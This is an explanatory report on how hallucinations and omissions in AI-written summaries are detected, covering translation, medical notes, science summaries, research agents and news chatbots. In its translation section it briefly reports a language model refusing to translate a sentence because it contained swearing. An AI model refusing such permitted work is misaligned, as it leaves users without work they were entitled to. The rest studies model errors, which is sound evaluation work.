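Liu and colleagues go further and argue that people usually add information on purpose, to give context, while models more often make it up. If so, an unsupported claim is more likely to be true when a person wrote it. The recovery on science papers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody labelled each addition the way Cao and colleagues had. Journalists may also have had press releases or interviews that neither the models nor the checkers saw. GPT-5.4 judged its own summaries as well as the others,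 so small differences between the models mean little.

The study's other results are easier to misread because its "faithfulness" ratings mix what this report calls faithfulness and factuality. Human raters gave the human summaries higher marks on average, but they were instructed in the rating guide to consult reliable outside references when a claim rested on general knowledge. A summary could therefore get full marks even if it added true background information that was not in the source.

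### Whether summaries should add true background

People who want strict faithfulness and people who want useful background disagree about what a summary is for, and better detectors won't resolve that. The case for allowing background is strongest for general readers. Someone who sees "Mr Juncker" in a one-sentence summary may not know who he is, and a check that removes his job title makes the summary worse. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) traced many of the names in human-written summaries that were true but not supported by the source to a knowledge base. Additions that can be traced this way are much easier to defend than ones a model happened to get right.

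Rules for judging free-standing answers are more lenient still. One set of instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tells the judge to flag content only if it contradicts the reference answer, contradicts itself or gets a specific checkable detail wrong. Content isn't flagged just because it's missing from the reference answer. "Jean-Claude" passes under that rule but fails under a source-only rule, so detection scores for the two tasks are based on different sets of errors.

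The case for strictness applies even to true additions, because readers generally assume that a summary tells them what the document says. Suppose a witness describes the driver of a red car but doesn't name him, and a summary of her statement includes his name, which the police have since confirmed. A lawyer who reads the summary will think that the witness identified him.

A checker that allows true additions must also search for outside evidence, which may not exist for a new or private document. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract of the team's unpublished paper and found eight errors, such as "eight metrics" where the paper has seven. A reader could find that mistake by counting the metrics in the paper, but not by searching the web.

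A sensible compromise is to check the source first and look for outside evidence only where the source offers no support. In Cao and colleagues' data, this would clear about two thirds of the entities without any search. An editor could then delete the false additions and, depending on the reader, either delete the true ones too or keep them with a reference. For a legal or medical record, the default should be to delete even true additions, because they can still mislead someone about what the record contains. For a news digest, I expect most readers would want the title.

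### When the source is wrong or out of date

In the cases discussed so far, the source has been accurate. Qi and colleagues explicitly assume that the news articles in their benchmark are correct, so the benchmark contains no summary that is faithful to its article but false.

The passage about Taylor Swift misnames her album *1989* as *1988*. The table shows the verdict each check would give on four possible summaries of it, if the check worked perfectly.

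| Summary | Source only | Outside evidence only | Support from either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "1988" | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Corrects it to "1989" | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Adds a true fact about the singer | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Adds a false fact about the singer | Flag | Flag | Flag |

When the source is wrong, the method in the last column passes both the mistake and the correction. Liu and colleagues used this method for their main results, pooling the source and the web pages. If the two conflicted, the verdict depended on GPT-5.4, so a high score in that test doesn't guarantee that a summary is true.

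Running the two checks separately is more useful than combining them into a single score, which hides two kinds of case. If the source supports a claim but reliable outside evidence contradicts it, the source is probably wrong, and an editor can go back to whoever wrote it. If the source contradicts a claim that outside evidence supports, the summariser may have corrected a mistake in the source without saying so, as Llama 4 Scout did when it changed a false date for the Battle of White Mountain.

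A similar problem arises when a source was correct but is now out of date. Hu and colleagues give the example of the claim that Trump is president of the United States, which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. (It has been true again since January 2025.) A 2018 article that calls him president will always support the claim, so a summary of it written in 2022 could be faithful and still mislead a reader who doesn't see the article's date.

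Outside evidence needs to describe the world on the date of the text, but it can also describe a later time. For articles from 2016, the knowledge base that GPT-4o wrote for FHSumBench described Trump as the 45th president, serving from 2017 to 2021. A checker using that description could accept "President Trump" in a summary of a story about his election campaign. Comparing the summary with the story would correctly flag the title, because he didn't hold the office yet.

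Attributing claims to the source solves part of the problem. "The article gives the album's title as *1988*" is both faithful to the source and true. "In March, the bank said regulators would rule in June" stays true even if the regulators later postpone their decision. A translator who notices a wrong date can keep it and add a note. The note would fail a strict source check, so the checker needs a way to recognise text that is clearly marked as the translator's own.

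Attribution also helps when sources disagree. For the sets of news articles, Liu and colleagues told the models to give both versions of a conflicting fact, such as the number of casualties, and name the source of each. A summary that gives only one figure can pass a source check because one article supports it, even though another contradicts it.

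## What source checks catch and miss in real use

Translation companies, hospitals and newsrooms deal with errors that no researcher selected or inserted. Reports from these settings show which kinds of mistakes occur together in working products and how they affect people. They don't establish the error rate of a different product, because the rate depends on the texts, instructions and model.

### Small additions in commercial translations

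Lisa Vasileva and Karin Sim of Language Weaver, a machine translation business, noticed that the company's quality-estimation software sometimes rated a translation "good" when people had rated it only "adequate". In some of these cases, a language model had added material that the software missed. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, they test two ways to find such additions.

The first uses word alignment, which links each word of a translation to the source words it corresponds to:

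1. Run an alignment program on the source and the translation.
2. Go through the translation and find the words that have no link.
3. Flag the translation if two or more of these words occur in a row.

In the French example about kidnapped aid workers, the check would probably pass "kidnapped by Somali pirates", because "Somali" is the only word without a counterpart in the source. Flagging single words would catch the error, but Vasileva and Sim found that this raised too many false alarms.

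The second method is a quality-estimation model that scores translations from 0 to 2 and flags those with low scores. It was trained on about 850,000 sentence pairs in 29 language pairs, and then on artificial examples of added content.

| Test set | Translations | With additions | Alignment: precision / recall | Quality estimation: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, mostly refusals and comments | 4,901 | 54 | 89% / 100% | 86% / 80% |
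| Additions reported by the company's editors | 44 | 22 | 95% / 95% | 100% / 36% |
| Examples from the company's developers | 955 | 239 | 20% / 34% | 98% / 54% |
| Additions of a word or two | 197 | 22 | 22% / 77% | 100% / 18% |

Both methods did well on the public data, where a typical error was a model refusing to translate a sentence because it contained swearing. The sound translations in that set had all received perfect scores in an earlier evaluation, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the errors. The alignment check also caught all 695 translations with an artificial preface such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation in Italian". The second set has no sound translations, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

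The alignment check caught 17 of the 22 smallest additions but also flagged 59 of the 175 other translations. Strictly speaking, only three of those 59 false alarms were cases of explicitation, where the translation states something the source only implies. Many of the others came from faulty alignment or ordinary differences between languages. In one, children "get" 56 toy pieces in English, while the Italian uses a three-word phrase meaning "will have at their disposal". The aligner failed to link the whole phrase to "get".

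A better aligner should remove many of these false alarms, but it won't settle whether a real addition is an error. Vasileva and Sim give several examples of real additions from newer models. One model wrote out "New South Wales" when translating "NSW government architect" into Italian. Another translation turned "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's shop. Both additions help Italian readers, and professional translators approved them.

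A Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named the country as North Korea. The paper treats this as a hallucination that could be politically insensitive. In all three cases, the alignment check looks for a run of words without a counterpart. A checker that can expand the abbreviation can accept "New South Wales" without further evidence, but whether "Shop" and "North Korea" are acceptable depends on the surrounding text. If the previous sentence had named North Korea, the Dutch version would have been a reasonable clarification, so a checker that reads one sentence at a time can't tell whether it is a hallucination.

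According to the paper, the additions that the alignment check missed were each one word long. One added "breathtaking" to the description of a balcony's sea view. Such an addition is harmless in most texts, but a hotel that advertises the view might be held responsible for the claim.

Together, the two methods caught all 71 additions in output from a customer trial, with a precision of 96%. Adding the quality-estimation model made no difference for the smallest additions, because the alignment check had already caught everything that model flagged.

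### Medical notes

Doctors increasingly use language models to turn recorded consultations into notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors compare 450 such notes with the transcripts. GPT-4, now several generations old, wrote the notes from 25 mock consultations under 18 set-ups.

Two doctors looked for note sentences that the transcript didn't support, and for clinically relevant transcript sentences that were missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

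| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were far more common. A perfect support check would have found all 84 major hallucinations and none of the 286 major omissions, so it would have missed 77% of the major errors. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because a doctor and patient may spend several sentences on something that takes up one line of a note, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

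A support check can also fail to distinguish good instructions from bad ones, because it counts unsupported sentences but not omissions. In one series of tests, the first version of the instructions led to 4 hallucinations and 61 major omissions in 25 notes. The last version led to 3 hallucinations and no major omissions.

About 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications. Another 30% were negations that contradicted what someone had said in the consultation, and Asgari and colleagues consider these the most worrying. Major hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient. Studying realistic notes is valuable mainly because it shows where in a medical note the dangerous errors occur, which a benchmark of news articles can't do.

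The overall rate of 1.47% is less useful because it includes versions that a company would be unlikely to release. One set-up, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, and the baseline instructions came from the company's own product. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

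Newer reports still describe problems with omissions. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of a tool built into hospital records. Doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patient records.

Some designs could make omissions worse while reducing hallucinations. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that checks its own draft summary in two ways. For each sentence, it averages the share of the model's attention that went to the source as each token was written, so shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for three tokens give a score of 0.7. It also tests whether the source entails the sentence. The system then revises the weakly supported parts.

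Before writing the draft, however, the system discards the source sentences it rates as least important. If one of those mentions an allergy, the draft will probably leave it out, and neither support test is designed to detect the omission.

Spoken consultations add another difficulty because people change their minds. In one test scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace instead, but a commercial note-taking program listed the thumb splint as applied. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) takes this example from a preprint by Fox and colleagues, who tested three such programs on 142 consultations.

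Comparing the note with the full transcript exposes the mistake. But a checker that keeps only the best-matching passage, as SummaC does, might find the clinician's first suggestion and accept the note. The later correction resembles the false sentence less closely, so it may not affect the score.

Sometimes the text given to the checker is itself wrong. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription of her appointment and later found a false claim about drug use in a medical letter.

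One patient's medical record included a false claim that she had taken a drug. If the summariser invented the claim, comparing the summary with the transcript would have caught it. But if the transcription program misheard a word, the transcript would contain the same error, and someone would need to check the recording. The patient spotted the error because she knew she had never taken the drug. Her case shows that such errors can reach a medical record, but not how often they do.

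### Summaries that broaden a study's claims

A summary of a scientific paper can be misleading without adding any new names, numbers or events. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes:

- A claim about the people studied becomes a claim about a whole category, such as "patients".
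- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of results becomes a recommendation.

The examples in the table are shortened.

| Original conclusion | Model's summary |
|---|---|
| Weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment for this group |
| Among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Every additional healthy choice lowers the risk |
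| The results support using the Mediterranean diet to prevent further heart disease | Doctors should consider it a preferred diet for these patients |

Broad claims were more common in summaries of abstracts by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B than in the original abstracts, by 26 to 73 percentage points. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals. For 100 medical articles, the odds that a model's summary contained a broad claim were nearly five times those for an expert's summary of the same article. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with simply asking for a summary.

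These figures depend heavily on counting a change of tense as a broad claim. Under every prompt, the published results for the four older models show exactly as many summaries that introduced a broad claim as summaries that moved from the past tense to the present. Many readers would see little difference between "was associated with" and "is associated with". Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad claims are sometimes justified, and they didn't assess whether the evidence supported the ones they counted. The dulaglutide summary is a more serious problem because a doctor could read it as a general statement about safety.

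### Whether entailment catches a dropped qualifier

A strict entailment check should catch some dropped qualifiers and allow others. "The drug helped some patients under 18" entails "The drug helped some patients". But "The drug helped every patient under 18" doesn't entail "The drug helped every patient". If $A(x)$ means that patient $x$ is under 18 and $C(x)$ means that the drug helped $x$, then

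$$\exists x\,(A(x) \wedge C(x)) \models \exists x\,C(x), \qquad \forall x\,(A(x) \rightarrow C(x)) \not\models \forall x\,C(x).$$

A summary can safely leave out a detail of an event, but not a limit on a general rule. For example, a summary of a report that pirates kidnapped aid workers can leave out the pirates, but a summary of a clinical trial should include the age group studied.

Summaries of research often fall between these cases. "The drug helps patients" doesn't specify whether it helps some, most or all of them, so it is unclear what evidence would entail it. A checker that accepts very probable inferences may pass it. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't run automatic checkers on their summaries, so we don't know how many of the broad claims an entailment checker would flag. Their pairs of originals and summaries would be a good way to test this directly.

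The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. *SciZoom* (2026) used an entailment program to check very short summaries by five models against abstracts. The program rated more than 89% of the summaries as entailed and at most 0.4% as contradicted. These scores don't show whether the summaries kept their qualifiers or the program overlooked missing ones.

A language-model judge may also be lenient because it favors broad claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models consistently gave broad scientific statements higher ratings than laypeople did. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that no dedicated measure of overclaiming exists and uses signs of certainty in the wording instead.

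*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested an entailment classifier on summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record. One annotator rated 51 summaries for six kinds of problem on a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful. Claims that went beyond the trial data were the worst problem, averaging 1.55. The classifier's scores had almost no correlation with these ratings (−0.06).

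Williams argues that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score if nothing in the record contradicts it. But a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts should count as neutral, so this would be a fault in the classifier, not in entailment as a test. The classifier was small and compared each sentence with the whole trial record, which is hard for programs trained mainly on short texts. Its average scores were only 0.16 to 0.25, so it rated most sentences as poorly supported. The study had one annotator and 51 summaries, so the result is mainly a reason to test such a classifier before using it on medical texts.

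### Conclusions drawn from many sources

The problem is harder when a model combines many documents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies reports that language models wrote after searching the web. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports only a weaker or narrower one.

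In one example, a report claimed that combining three techniques would keep a very large model fast. The cited evidence showed that each technique can reduce costs in particular settings, but nobody had tested them together. Splitting the sentence into separate claims would hide the false conclusion.

Their method therefore looks for evidence against a conclusion as well as for it:

1. Extract the report's main conclusions.
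2. Search the cited documents for supporting evidence.
3. Search the same documents for evidence that limits or contradicts each conclusion.
4. Group the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point are side by side.
5. Have a language model score each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

The table shows the share of conclusions that the researchers consider materially misleading (a score of 3 or more) on one of their four question sets.

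| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

The shares may be too high. A person scored a sample of the conclusions and gave at least 3 to 62% of those the judge had scored 3 or higher. Two people gave the same score only 58% of the time, but were within one point of each other 96% of the time. Deciding whether a conclusion is too strong is evidently harder than finding an invented name.

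The models reached misleading conclusions partly because they often hadn't read their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts from search results. Supplying the full documents and telling the models to match their claims to the evidence worked much better together than either did alone. The combination reduced the share of misleading conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

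This seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy backfired, but their prompt warned generally about inaccuracies, while the later one dealt specifically with the strength of claims. The later study also used much newer models.

### News summaries and chatbots' answers

In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarised phone notifications condensed BBC News alerts into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a US insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the feature for news apps. Checking the summary against the alerts would have exposed the error without any knowledge of the case, because the alerts didn't report that he had shot himself.

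The false claim also appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had reason to trust it and to blame the BBC when they learned it was wrong. An error rate doesn't measure that harm. But complaints can't be used to estimate the error rate, because people don't complain about correct summaries.

Broadcasters have run larger audits of chatbots that answer questions about the news. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sourcing, and 20% had major problems with accuracy.

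The 20% includes both outdated information and invented details, and the headline figures don't separate them, so it isn't the share of answers that a source check would flag. Anyone who opens the cited article can see that a detail was invented, but an outdated statement may match an old article exactly. According to the German broadcaster DW, the journalists compared the answers with their own expertise and professional sources, so they could catch both kinds of error.

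An earlier BBC study comes closer to a source check, because the BBC had the original articles and could see what a chatbot had changed. DW reports that almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors.

Sourcing problems also fall into two groups. If an answer attributes a statement to an article that doesn't contain it, a checker can catch the mistake by opening the article. When the answer gives no source, the checker has to find evidence first, as for any free-standing claim. EBU (2025) found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, largely because of poor sourcing, so that figure is a poor measure of how often Gemini misstated the news.

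The later audit used the BBC study's method, but the EBU warns against comparing the two studies' results directly because many more publishers took part in the later one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quotes the October 2025 results in July 2026, alongside a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. The assistants have changed since the audit, so its rates may no longer apply to what those respondents read.

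Some failures would pass even a careful check against the source. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, subtly making conspiracy theories seem legitimate. For example, a summary could describe a conspiracy theory accurately but leave out the article's rebuttal, and the article would still support every sentence.
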